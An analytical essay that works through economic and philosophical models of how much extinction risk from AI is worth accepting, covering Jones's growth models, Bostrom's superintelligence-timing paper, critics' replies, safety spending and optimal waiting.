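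Under the rule, the acceptable risk also depends on how rich someone is. In an interview for SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones pointed out that an extra thousand dollars is worth more to a poor person, so poorer countries may be more willing to take the risk. With a gamma of 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at 2.5 years of consumption. That person would accept the 2% yearly risk that the average American should refuse.

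The first model makes AI look better than it should by assuming that people who stop using AI have no economic growth at all. In a post about Jones's paper, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, Tom Houlden adds ordinary growth of 2% a year and spreads the risk over time. In one of his cases, the best length of time to use AI falls from 37 years to 15, and in another, AI is no longer worth using at all.

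### One gamble for lasting growth

The second model includes ordinary growth from the start. People face the whole risk once, when they adopt AI, and survivors then enjoy its benefits for ever. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite immediately, which Jones calls a singularity. AI may also halve the death rate, raising life expectancy to 200. These are the break-even risks:

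| Gamma | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

With a gamma of 2, infinite consumption raises the break-even risk only from 4.9% to 7.1%, because the value of a year of life today is already close to its maximum. Jones gives death a value of 0 and a year of the average American's life a value of 6, and on that scale the maximum is 7. Doubling consumption raises the value of a year to 6.5, and a tenfold increase raises it to 6.9.

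If people would otherwise stay at today's level for ever, going from 6 to 7 would justify a risk of 1 in 7. But ordinary growth also brings people closer to the ceiling. In the model, the weight on later years falls by 2% a year, which combines a 1% discount rate with the 1% death rate. Consumption also grows by 2% a year, and because the two rates are equal, ordinary growth delivers half of the possible gain. The break-even risk is therefore 1/7 × 1/2 = 1/14, or 7.1%.

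The break-even formula 1 − S/G gives the same result. The average discounted year is worth 6.5 without AI and 7 with infinite consumption, and 1 − 6.5/7 is 7.1%. With 10% growth, the average year is worth about 6.83, which gives 4.9%.

Jones told SIEPR that 10% growth "would be just as good as a singularity". That is roughly true when gamma is 2 or 3. With near-logarithmic utility, any upper limit on utility is much higher, and infinite consumption raises the break-even risk from 35% to 93%. If gamma is 1 or less, infinite consumption would be worth any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and prefers values above 1.

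The blog post *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024) reports that measured values of gamma are around 1.5. At that value, Jones's formula gives a break-even risk of about 10% for fast growth and 17% for a singularity. The 5% risk that the median AI researcher gave in 2023 would be acceptable at this gamma, but slightly too high at a gamma of 2. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% would be too high for fast growth at either gamma.

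Measured values of gamma may not apply to extinction. Economists infer them from how people save, work and handle ordinary financial risks. *The Economics of p(doom)* warns that a person's wish for steady consumption may be a poor guide to how much existential risk humanity should accept.

### Why longer lives change the answer

Halving the death rate makes a much larger difference than infinite wealth. With a gamma of 2 and 10% growth, it raises the break-even risk from 4.9% to 29%. Almost all of the 29% comes from longer life, since the formula would still give about 26% if AI halved the death rate and left growth at 2%.

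Income has diminishing returns because people buy the most important things first, but a healthy person's 150th year of life could be as good as the 50th. In Jones's model it is, apart from discounting. Lower mortality can also offset the risk of extinction directly, because someone who cares only about staying alive can trade a chance of dying from cancer for an equal chance of dying from AI. Bostrom's 2026 model, which starts from years of life instead of income, relies on the same fact.

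However, a life expectancy of 200 is a bold assumption. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert expected Americans to live about 12% longer in 2100 if AI progress is rapid than if it is slow. With that gain, a gamma of 2 and 10% growth, Jones's formula gives a break-even risk of about 10%, which is twice the figure for growth alone and a third of that for a doubled lifespan.

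The effect of a lower discount rate, which gives the distant future more weight, also depends on whether AI lengthens life. If AI brings only wealth, a lower rate reduces the break-even risk, because extinction would destroy a future that counts for more, and much of that future would have been rich even without AI. In Jones's example, the break-even risk for infinite consumption with a gamma of 2 drops from 7.1% to 3.1%. As the combined rate of discounting and mortality approaches zero, so does the break-even risk.

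If AI also halves the death rate, a lower discount rate has the opposite effect, raising the break-even risk from 30% to 91%. In this example, future years are discounted at 0.55% a year without AI and 0.05% with it. A constant benefit that lasts forever is worth 11 times as much at 0.05% as at 0.55%, so even a small chance of it can outweigh everything people would have without AI.

The 91% depends on counting people who haven't been born. The model holds the birth rate constant, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. Jones also gives a simpler example without permanent population growth. If the same number of people are born each year and each lives twice as long, the population eventually doubles. Someone who adds up everybody's welfare without discounting would accept a 50% risk of extinction to achieve that.

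Harsimony shows that the acceptable risk of extinction depends heavily on how additional people are valued. In his examples, AI brings infinite consumption and doubles population growth from 1% to 2% a year. The acceptable risk is 52% if everyone's welfare is added up, and 36% or 8% in two versions where each additional person adds less value than the one before.

The 36% is unreliable because harsimony simplifies the calculation by setting the starting population to 1. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so the people alive at the start have the same value as extinction, which makes later population growth look enormously valuable. The same growth would count for far less if the calculation started with today's population of billions.

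### Testing the value of life

Jones says that setting the utility of death at zero is harmless, because a scale can start anywhere. The distance between death and life today matters, however, and it is based on the estimate that a year of life is worth six years of consumption. If a year of life were worth only three, the break-even risk for infinite consumption with a gamma of 2 would rise from 7.1% to 12.5%.

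*The Economics of p(doom)* shows how the acceptable risk of extinction changes when life is worth much more. It compares 1.75% growth without an AI takeover with much faster growth after one. With 30% growth after a takeover, a discount rate of 3% and a gamma of 1.5, the highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction is 0.28%, or 45% with logarithmic utility. In the same example, people would accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after the takeover, or 42 years with logarithmic utility.

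Using Jones's value of life would raise the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%. The difference comes from the level of consumption at which life becomes worthless. *The Economics of p(doom)* sets this at bare subsistence, and its results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that amount. For someone who spends $47,000 a year, subsistence would cost one dollar a year. The value of life would already be so close to its maximum that more wealth could add almost nothing, and a year of life would be worth more than 400 years of consumption. Jones's figure of six years is much more credible because it reflects what people pay for safety, so the 0.28% is a poor guide to how much risk is acceptable.

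Other assumptions make Jones's own figures too high. He considers only extinction, but some catastrophes could be worse than death. If collapse were worth −7, as bad as the best possible life is good, the 7.1% would fall to 3.6%.

He also treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone dies, because each person faces the same danger in both cases. He acknowledges that many people consider the chance of extinction worse, and counting it as worse would lower the break-even risks. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) offers one reason to treat the two differently, which is that people who care about their descendants can partly make up for their own mortality by having children, but they can't make up for extinction this way.

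*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* objects more broadly that consumption and survival leave out much of what makes a life good. A rich person with nothing useful to do, as in Bostrom's solved world, gets the highest score in Jones's model. Close friendships and meaningful work would count only if they showed up as consumption.

### Spending money to reduce the risk

Jones's two models take the danger as given, although people could pay to reduce it. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) assumes that AI will be built and calculates what share of economic output should go towards making it safer. Jones begins with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more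 than the average annual output per person of $85,000.

In Jones's main example, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction after ten years, and no amount of money can remove more than half of that risk. Spending a full year's output would remove half of the removable part, lowering the risk to 0.75%. Jones concludes that it is best to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years. He then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output and was at least 1% in two thirds of the simulations. In a third, it was best to spend nothing, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. Jones gives no weight to future generations in any of these calculations.

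In the main example, Jones recommends spending more than a year and a half's output, which can't be right. Spending one year's output costs $85,000 per person and lowers the risk by 0.25 percentage points, which is worth only $25,000 at $10 million a life. The error appears to come from mixing units. The model measures income in ten-year periods but the value of life in single years of consumption, which makes life look ten times too valuable compared with the cost of protecting it.

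When the units match, the best amount to spend on reducing the risk in the main example is zero. If the risk is 5%, the median in the 2023 survey of researchers, the best amount is about 8% of output. The case for very large spending therefore depends on a higher risk than Jones assumed, or on cheaper ways to reduce it.

More modest proposals are easier to defend. In slides for an August talk with the same title, Jones (2025) says that spending $100 billion a year, about $300 per American, is straightforward to justify. At $10 million a life, a year of this spending pays for itself if it lowers the risk of extinction by 0.003 percentage points. That would require the money to be about two and a half times as effective as in his main example, which is quite possible for the first and most promising safety projects. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones recommended spending at least 1%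 of US output, or more than $310 billion a year.

Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a company that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research that makes AI more capable. The catastrophe in this model is an irreversible loss of human control, which people might survive. Gan puts the risk at 75% if the company goes ahead at full speed, based on judgements by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development.

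The company could instead devote all its computing power to safety for a while and then follow its original development plan. Computing power would have grown in the meantime, so the plan would take up a smaller share of it and leave more for safety. In Gan's scenario, this lowers the risk to 8%. Customers receive nothing in the first two years, but they lose only 13% of the value of five years of service because most of that value comes later. This approach fails if safety research is less productive than the scenario requires.

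Houlden modelled a smaller change, a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk of using AI from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause was worthwhile only when diminishing returns were weak and either the discount rate was low or the risk fell to 0.9%. He also calculated the best length for a pause, but in August 2025 he reported an error in that part of the code. The corrected results support pausing in more cases.

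### Who gets the growth and who takes the risk

In Jones's models, a single planner decides for everyone and gives everyone the same consumption. In practice, the gains from growth might go mainly to the owners of AI companies, while extinction would affect everybody. Someone whose income didn't rise would have no reason to accept any risk of extinction for the sake of growth.

*Hedging the Singularity* (2026) studies investors who buy shares in AI companies as insurance against a singularity that would otherwise hurt them. If the chance of a singularity is 0.5% a year and there is no risk of extinction, investors pay about 15.5 times yearly dividends for AI shares and 11 times for other shares. A risk of extinction makes this insurance less valuable, because shares are useless if everyone is dead. People without savings can't buy this insurance.

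The companies that decide how fast to develop AI may also weigh the risk differently from a planner. Jones suggested to SIEPR that AI entrepreneurs may be more willing to gamble than the average person. In the interview with Gilson, he described the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. A company that slows down can't stop the others, and each may believe it is safer than its rivals. He suggested taxing AI chips to pay for safety research.

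*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) replaces the planner with companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people. Each company divides its resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves its chance of winning but leaves less for safety. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more companies shifts resources from safety to speed and makes AGI more likely to end in disaster if it arrives. Above a certain market size, companies keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative.

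## Longer lives against the risk of everyone dying

Jones weighs survival against economic growth. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves money out and asks whether launching superintelligence would raise or lower the number of years that people alive today can expect to live. In his basic model, a launch either kills everyone immediately or goes well and gives people much longer lives. Only extinction therefore counts as collapse, not a loss of control that people survive. Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, so future generations have no weight in the calculation.

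### Surgery and Russian roulette

Bostrom argues that a world without superintelligence is also unsafe, because 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, mostly from ageing and disease. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom replies that everyone alive today will die without it too, most of them within a few decades.

Some critics compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, in which a healthy person risks death for almost nothing. Bostrom prefers to compare it to bypass surgery for a heart patient. Without the operation, the patient faces a small risk of death each day and can expect to live several more months. The operation could kill the patient at once, but if it succeeds, the patient would live many more years in better health, so even a high risk may be worth taking.

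The comparison rightly includes death in the baseline but exaggerates how soon it comes, since the heart patient has months left and the average person alive today has about 40 years. The patient also risks only their own life, whereas a failed launch would kill healthy people who never agreed to the risk. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population for a launch.

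Bostrom also posted the paper on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, and answered critics there. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that a planner rather than the patient decides on this surgery. Bostrom replied that analyzing the risks and benefits can be useful no matter who decides.

### The break-even risk in years of life

Bostrom estimates how much longer people would live without superintelligence by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from a global life expectancy of about 73. He rounds the result to 40 years.

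He assumes that after a successful launch, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of people that age die each year. If that risk stayed constant, people would live about another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people an expected (1 − x) × 1,400 years. Never launching gives them 40. Launching is better when

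x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

This is the break-even formula 1 − S/G, with a baseline (S) of 40 years and a utopia (G) of 1,400. A 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth 42 years, slightly more than the 40 years people already have. If superintelligence added only 20 years, perhaps because ageing proved too hard to stop, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

The general formula also allows for a change in the quality of life. Let m0 be the yearly chance of death before the launch and m1 the yearly chance after a successful one, and let q0 and q1 be the quality of a year of life before and after. Life expectancy is 1/m, so a life is worth q/m, and launching is better when

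x < 1 − (q0 × m1)/(q1 × m0)

If each year after the launch is twice as good as a year now, the break-even risk in the 60-year case rises from 33% to 67%. In the 1,400-year case it rises only from 97.1% to 98.6%, because it was already close to 100%.

Several commenters on LessWrong called the 1,400 years arbitrary, and some expected superintelligence to make life far longer than that. Bostrom agreed that he had chosen the number "somewhat arbitrarily". He wanted to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high, because some opponents of AI claim or imply the opposite. At the risks that most researchers consider likely, that point needs nothing close to 1,400 years:

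| Probability that the launch kills everyone | Extra years of life needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4 |
| 5% | 2.1 |
| 10% | 4.4 |
| 1 in 6 | 8 |
| 50% | 40 |
| 90% | 360 |

If the risk is 5%, as the median researcher estimates, success would need to add only a little over two years to the average life to justify the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected people to live ten years longer with rapid AI progress than with slow progress. That gain would justify a risk of 20%, although many people alive today would die too soon to gain that much. The assumption of very long lives matters most to people who think the risk is very high, because at Irving's estimate of 50%, a successful launch would have to double the years people have left.

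Russian roulette with one bullet in a six-chamber revolver carries a 1 in 6 risk of death. By this arithmetic, even roulette is a good bet if survivors gain more than eight years of life. The disagreement over roulette and surgery is therefore about how much survivors would gain and whether adding up expected years is the right way to choose.

### Diminishing returns and discounting

The basic formula treats a life of 1,400 years as 35 times as good as one of 40. Bostrom doubts that most people value their years this way. He thinks most would refuse a coin flip in which heads doubles their remaining years and tails kills them immediately, and might still refuse if heads also paid $10,000 or added another year of life. If every year were equally valuable, any such bonus would make the flip worth taking.

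Refusing to gamble on a longer life makes sense if each extra year is worth less than the one before. Bostrom models this by making the value of x years proportional to x^(1 − gamma). His main estimate of gamma, 0.26, comes from health economics research. This gamma isn't comparable with Jones's, which applies to consumption.

With a gamma of 0.26, doubling the length of a life makes it only 1.67 times as good. The break-even risk of death for doubling one's remaining years is then 40%, so a 50% risk is too high. For a launch, the break-even risk becomes 1 − (S/G)^0.74. It falls from 97% to 93% if the launch would give people 1,400 years, and from 33% to 26% if it would give them 60.

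These reductions are small, but a gamma of 0.26 may be too low for a gamble that risks immediate death. It implies that people would accept a one-in-three chance of dying today to double the years they have left, and many would surely refuse. Someone who would accept at most a 7% risk for the same gain has a gamma of about 0.9, and their break-even risk for 1,400 years is only 30%. Nobody knows whether the pattern the health economists found for ordinary lifespans also holds over centuries.

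Discounting can make an even larger difference. At a discount rate of 3% a year, which Bostrom uses in many of his examples, a year of life a century from now counts for only about a twentieth of a year today. His assumptions then give these break-even risks for a choice between launching now and never launching:

| Life expectancy after success | Every year equally good | Gamma of 0.26 |
|---|---|---|
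| 60 years, no discounting | 33% | 26% |
| 1,400 years, no discounting | 97% | 93% |
| 60 years, 3% discount rate | 15% | 11% |
| 1,400 years, 3% discount rate | 44% | 35% |
| 1,400 years, each twice as good, 3% discount rate | 72% | 61% |

The 97% therefore depends heavily on giving the distant future full weight. Discounting also makes the exact length of life less important. Bostrom told his critics that in his fuller models even a lifespan of a billion years wouldn't make an immediate launch best in every ordinary case. He is right, since replacing 1,400 years with a billion raises the 44% in the table only to 45%.

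Even 44% is probably too high, because the model assumes a constant death rate, while real deaths come mostly in old age. A constant rate that gives people 40 more years on average is 2.5% a year, about three times the actual rate. This affects the result only with discounting, since the average is 40 years either way. The model's early deaths then make the baseline look worse than it is. If everyone instead lived for exactly 40 more years, the 44% would fall to 28%.

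### Who gains most from an early launch

Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch. Old and sick people may not live long enough to benefit from a later one. Poor people and others with hard lives have less to lose, and would gain more from a much better world.

Without discounting, age hardly affects the choice between launching now and never launching. The break-even risk is 99.6% for someone with 5 years left and 95.7% for someone with 60. At a 3% discount rate, the break-even risk falls to 86% for the older person and 15% for the younger one, assuming each would otherwise live exactly those remaining years. A 30% risk would then be worth taking for the older person but not for the younger one.

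Prioritarian ethical theories give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Bostrom thinks this strengthens the case for speed, even though poor countries have younger populations, who might seem better able to wait. He points out that life expectancy at birth is more than 25 years lower in the poorest countries than in the richest. A younger population narrows the gap in average remaining years, but doesn't close it.

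It is less clear whether old people count as worse off, since they have fewer years left but have already lived longer. Bostrom doubts that the years already lived should matter on their own. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 without a treatment that would let them live to 50, but there is only one dose. The 10-year-old doesn't seem to have a stronger claim to it just because they have lived less.

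Bostrom finds it more plausible to compare total lifespans. In rich countries, people now aged about 80 may have the shortest lifespans, because the young will benefit from decades of medical progress and the very oldest have already lived longer than most people ever will. Giving priority to people with the shortest lives would then favour an earlier launch. He is unsure whether the same is true in poor countries, where many children die.

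The case for the poor works only if the new treatments reach them. One commenter asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got to live for 1,400 years. Averaged over everyone, the gain would be less than a thousandth of a year, and the break-even risk would be about 1 in 80,000.

Less extreme inequality has a much smaller effect on the average. If one person in ten got 1,400 years and the rest gained nothing, average life expectancy would still rise to 176 years, and the break-even risk would be 77%. But nine people in ten would be risking their lives for no benefit. Bostrom notes that some countries and individuals might gain more than others, but treats the question as outside the scope of his paper.

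### The "full cup" view

According to what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, it is bad to die before about 70, but living far beyond 70 is not much better than reaching it. A life is like a cup, and there is no point in pouring more once it is full.

This view favours a later launch, because extra centuries of life lose most of their value and the young, who haven't yet had a full life, have the most to lose. The old have little at stake either way. A prioritarian would also count the young as worse off and give their interests more weight.

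Suppose a 30-year-old can expect to live 36 of the 40 years before age 70. If years after 70 are worth nothing, even perfect medicine can add only four valuable years, and the break-even risk is 1 − 36/40, or 10%. If AI also makes each year twice as good, the break-even risk rises to 55%. A supporter of the full-cup view might therefore still accept a large risk for the sake of a better life, rather than a longer one.

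Bostrom thinks the view confuses old age with the illness, loneliness and loss of independence that often come with it. People might want many more years if they could spend them in youthful health among friends and family. He cites Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues (1998), who asked hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of a remaining year they would trade for excellent health. More than two thirds would give up at most a month. The people who made decisions for the patients underestimated how reluctant the patients were to lose time.

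The study is good evidence that old people value their lives even in poor health. But the patients were considering only one year, and someone who wants another year at 80 may still not care much about living to 1,000. Another commenter pointed out that societies give extreme longevity almost no priority. If extra years are worth nothing, only quality matters, and the break-even risk is 1 − q0/q1. A longer life would then justify no risk unless it was also better, and a life that was 10% better would justify a risk of about 9%.

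### Future people and other things people care about

Bostrom's most frequent critics object that people care about more than their own years of life. Kulveit argued that people also want their children to be happy, the world to continue, and their surroundings to make sense.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, asked what a politician would say if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until death. He expected nearly any politician to call it a catastrophe, yet nothing would have gone wrong in a calculation that counts only the welfare of existing people. Habryka also pointed out that earlier generations could have used the same reasoning to stake everything on a slim chance of immortality, and if they had lost, nobody alive today would exist.

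Bostrom replied that the paper covers only one part of a fuller moral view, and that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view as a complete account of what matters. He compared it to one group of members in a "moral parliament", in which different ethical theories share influence over a decision. He argued that working out what each theory implies is useful because ethics may be too complicated to analyse all at once.

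He also answered some of Kulveit's points directly. He expected concern for ageing parents, which favours an earlier launch, to roughly cancel out concern for children, which favours a later one. He said AI might help people understand the world better by explaining it to them. He also said the wish that humanity continue belonged in a separate analysis of existential risk, which he had put off and might never write.

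That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but the paper doesn't always keep to it. It presents surgery as the appropriate comparison without adding that this holds only from one point of view. Habryka complained about this, and Häggström called the paper's statement of its limits "a kind of deniability clause". Bostrom does write in the conclusion that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. When Kulveit predicted that people would quote the paper as if it did, Bostrom agreed this was plausible.

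The break-even risk is lower if people also care about humanity's survival. Suppose they value it as much as F extra years of their own lives, and that humanity is equally likely to survive without AI as after a successful launch. F is then added to both the 40 years of the baseline and the 1,400 years of utopia, so the break-even risk is 1 − (40 + F)/(1,400 + F). If F is 40, so that people care as much about humanity's future as about their own remaining lives, the risk drops only from 97% to 94%. If F is 1,400, it drops to 49%. If utopia adds only 20 years of life, the break-even risk is 33% when F is 0, 20% when F is 40, and 1.4% when F is 1,400.

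Concern for the future makes a greater difference if people can wait for AI to become safer. One commenter rebuilt Bostrom's timing model to test this, using a risk that starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. People who cared only about their own lives would launch after eight months, with a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If they accepted a tenth less, or 1,008 years, for the sake of future generations, they could wait 11 years, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%.

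Bostrom and his critics disagree about how much people care about future generations. Habryka cited rules on climate change and nuclear waste as evidence that governments plan for people not yet born. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on people alive now and leave debts to later generations. Another commenter mentioned a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which participants who were asked about human extinction in the plainest way didn't find it uniquely bad. This suggests that many people give future generations less weight than themselves, but it doesn't show that they give them no weight, which is what the calculation assumes.

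Häggström doubts that ordinary people would accept anything like Bostrom's figures even for themselves. He guesses that most would reject even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. Nobody in this debate cites a survey on this. If he is right, people either value long life far less or fear early death far more than the model assumes.

### Killing most people so that the rest live longer

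In a footnote, Bostrom says that the probability of doom in his models can also represent the expected share of the population that dies. A commenter concluded that killing 97% of people to give the other 3% another 1,400 years of life would then pass the same test as a launch with a 97% risk of killing everyone. The average would be 42 years, which is more than 40.

Most people would find the massacre monstrous, but it is better than the launch in one respect, because the survivors could have children and carry on civilization. The commenter concluded that anyone who cares even slightly about the future should consider the launch worse than the massacre.

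Bostrom answered that his simple model was never meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. It shows only that life expectancy would rise, and his later models account for diminishing returns. But diminishing returns only lower the acceptable figure. With a gamma of 0.26 and no discounting, killing 92% of people would still count as acceptable.

His other replies are stronger. Killing people may be morally different from letting technology progress, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. Some people also object to very unequal outcomes, even if everyone had an equal chance beforehand. The calculation leaves out both considerations, so a rise in life expectancy isn't enough to show that a launch is right. The distinction between killing and letting technology progress applies better to a government that declines to stop AI than to a company that launches a dangerous system itself.

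### Fates worse than death

Bostrom's formula gives collapse a value of zero, the same as immediate death. The commenter cousin_it objected that AI could lead to something worse than death, for example by letting a few powerful people keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Medicine that could extend a good life to 1,400 years could presumably extend a miserable one just as long.

If every collapse meant 1,400 years as bad as the good years are good, the break-even risk would fall from 97% to 49%. If only one collapse in ten were like that and the rest killed everyone, it would fall to 88%. In this model, then, the danger of a terrible fate changes the answer much only if it is a large part of the total risk or if the fate is far worse than a good life is good.

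But Bostrom points out that an AI with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, so the acceptable chance of launching one could be higher than the acceptable chance of extinction, perhaps as high as 100%. This would follow only if the survivors' lives were good enough to make up for the deaths, and cousin_it's objection gives a reason to doubt that.

### Living longer without superintelligence

Several commenters argued that ordinary medicine, or AI that is less general and less independent than superintelligence, could extend life without putting everyone in danger. One complained that Bostrom models the pace of safety research in great detail but never estimates how likely such medical progress is.

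In the choice between launching now and never launching, better medicine raises the baseline, which is the number of years people would have left without superintelligence. If people had 200 years left instead of 40, the break-even risk for a 1,400-year life would still be 86%. The effect is much larger if superintelligence offers only a modest gain. If success means 60 years, raising the baseline from 40 to 50 halves the break-even risk, from 33% to 17%.

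Medical progress matters even more if the launch can wait. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment, expected within five years, that slows age-related decline by 90%. Fewer people would then die during a 50-year wait for safer AI than would die in 10 years at present death rates.

A commenter called quetzal_rainbow suggested cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. If a small chance of a very long life justifies a large risk, it should also justify cryonics, which doesn't endanger anyone else. If cryonics gave everyone a 50% chance of being revived and living another 1,400 years, the baseline would rise to 740 years and the break-even risk would fall to 47%. But reviving the dead might require superintelligence, so cryonics is a better argument for delaying the launch than for never building AI.

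Bostrom agreed that progress in either field would be a good reason to launch later. He thinks there is a decent chance that current methods already preserve people well enough, but hardly anyone uses them, and he sees formidable social obstacles. He expects people to adopt life-extending medicine more readily, though progress has been slow so far and expensive treatments might not reach most of the world. AI short of superintelligence could speed up the research, but clinical trials would still take time.

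He also pointed out that longer lives wouldn't protect people from nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, which could be devastating for those alive even if humanity eventually recovered. He wrote that if people could become safe from both ordinary death and such disasters, it would be in their own interest to approach AI much more slowly and cautiously.

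## Going ahead now or waiting

The break-even risks so far come mostly from comparing launching superintelligence now with never launching it, but people may also be able to launch it later. A patient who would accept a dangerous operation may still prefer to wait for a better surgeon.

Waiting helps only if safety work makes progress in the meantime. It also does harm, because people die during the wait and miss the benefits, while other dangers such as war and pandemics continue. The best time to launch is when another year of waiting would do as much harm as good.

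### A simplified model of waiting

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a launch today has a 50% risk of killing everyone and that safety work reduces this risk at a rate of k a year. People die at a rate of m a year while they wait. Suppose also that the only thing of value is a person living to see a successful launch, so life before the launch has no value.

Suppose the risk starts at 50%, k is 10%, and m is 2.5%, the death rate implied by the 40 remaining years in Bostrom's basic model. In the first year, safety work adds about 5 percentage points to the chance of success and deaths take away 1.25 points (2.5% of 50%), so waiting is better. Once the risk has fallen to 20%, another year of safety work adds only 2 points and deaths also take away 2 points (2.5% of 80%), so that is the time to launch.

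In general, a person's chance of surviving a wait of t years and then the launch is e^(−mt) × (1 − 0.5 × e^(−kt)). This is highest when the risk has fallen to

m/(k + m)

With k at 10% and m at 2.5%, the wait lasts 9 years. Waiting gives someone alive today a 64% chance of living to see a successful launch, compared with 50% if the launch happens today.

A person who cares about the survival of humanity, rather than their own, would replace m with the yearly risk of human extinction from other causes. If that risk is 0.1%, again an assumption, the results are very different:

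| Rate at which the risk falls (k) | Launch at a risk of (m = 2.5%) | Wait | Launch at a risk of (m = 0.1%) | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 71% | none | 9% | 170 years |
| 10% a year | 20% | 9 years | 1% | 39 years |
| 100% a year | 2.4% | 3 years | 0.1% | 6 years |

A rate of 100% removes about 63% of the risk in a year, because the reduction applies continuously to the risk that is left.

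For people who want to live to see the launch, both very slow and very fast progress on safety favour little or no wait. At 1% a year, the deaths during any wait outweigh the gain in safety, and progress of 100% a year completes most of the safety work soon. With a starting risk of 50% and a death rate of 2.5% a year, the best wait is at most about 9.3 years, whatever the rate of progress.

The two goals can conflict. At a k of 10%, launching after 39 years gives humanity a 95% chance of surviving, compared with 79% after 9 years. But about 62% of the people alive today would die during the longer wait, so someone alive today would have only a 37% chance of living to see a successful launch, compared with 50% if the launch were immediate. People who agree on the risk and the pace of safety work can therefore still disagree by decades about when to launch.

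Bostrom describes a similar model, Binder's from 2021, that weighs the danger that builds up while waiting against the one-time danger of launching. In that model, the best time to launch is when safety work no longer raises the chance of success faster than background dangers lower it. The formula above applies the same rule to a risk that falls at a constant rate.

The value of k is the hardest to know. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) guesses that a year of alignment research lowers a 50% risk by about one percentage point. That is slightly less than the 1.25 points lost to deaths, so waiting isn't worthwhile for someone who cares only about living to see the launch.

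The 2022 report compares the one point with other threats to humanity, using estimates from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. Ord gives nuclear war a 1 in 1,000 chance per century of causing an existential catastrophe, and engineered pandemics a 1 in 30 chance this century. If the pandemic risk is spread evenly, it is only about 0.03% a year, so a delay makes humanity safer. But if new biological tools concentrated most of that risk in a few years, an aligned superintelligence that arrived before those years could be worth some extra risk.

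### How long Bostrom's models would wait

Bostrom's own timing models count the years people live before the launch and give survivors a life expectancy of 1,400 years. These additions barely change the answer. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years. He then adds a 3% discount rate, a life twice as good after the launch, and diminishing returns to extra years. Each row of this table keeps the assumptions of the rows above it, with the risk falling by 10% a year:

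| Assumptions | Risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% discount rate | launch now | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | launch now | launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Diminishing returns | launch now | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting future years lengthens the wait because the centuries of life that a launch might add count for less, while the risk of dying soon from the launch still counts almost in full. But discounting can shorten the wait if life after the launch would be much better, because impatient people want that better life to start sooner.

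At a starting risk of 5%, the median estimate in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, launching immediately is best in all four versions. If faster safety work cut the risk by 50% a year, it would be worth waiting about seven months even in the first version.

Faster safety work also makes the eventual launch safer. Under the assumptions in the last row, a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year is still 21% at the best launch date. If it falls by 50% a year, the best launch date is only 3.6 years away, and the risk by then is 4%.

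The model gives strange results when safety progress is very slow or absent. With a 3% discount rate, a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 0.1% a year, the best choice is to wait 142 years. By then about 97% of the people whose interests the model counts would be dead, so for them this is nearly the same as never launching. With no safety progress and no discounting, the best choice is to launch immediately even at a risk of 95%, which Häggström finds appalling. This result follows from the same reasoning as the 97% break-even risk, because waiting can't help if the risk never falls.

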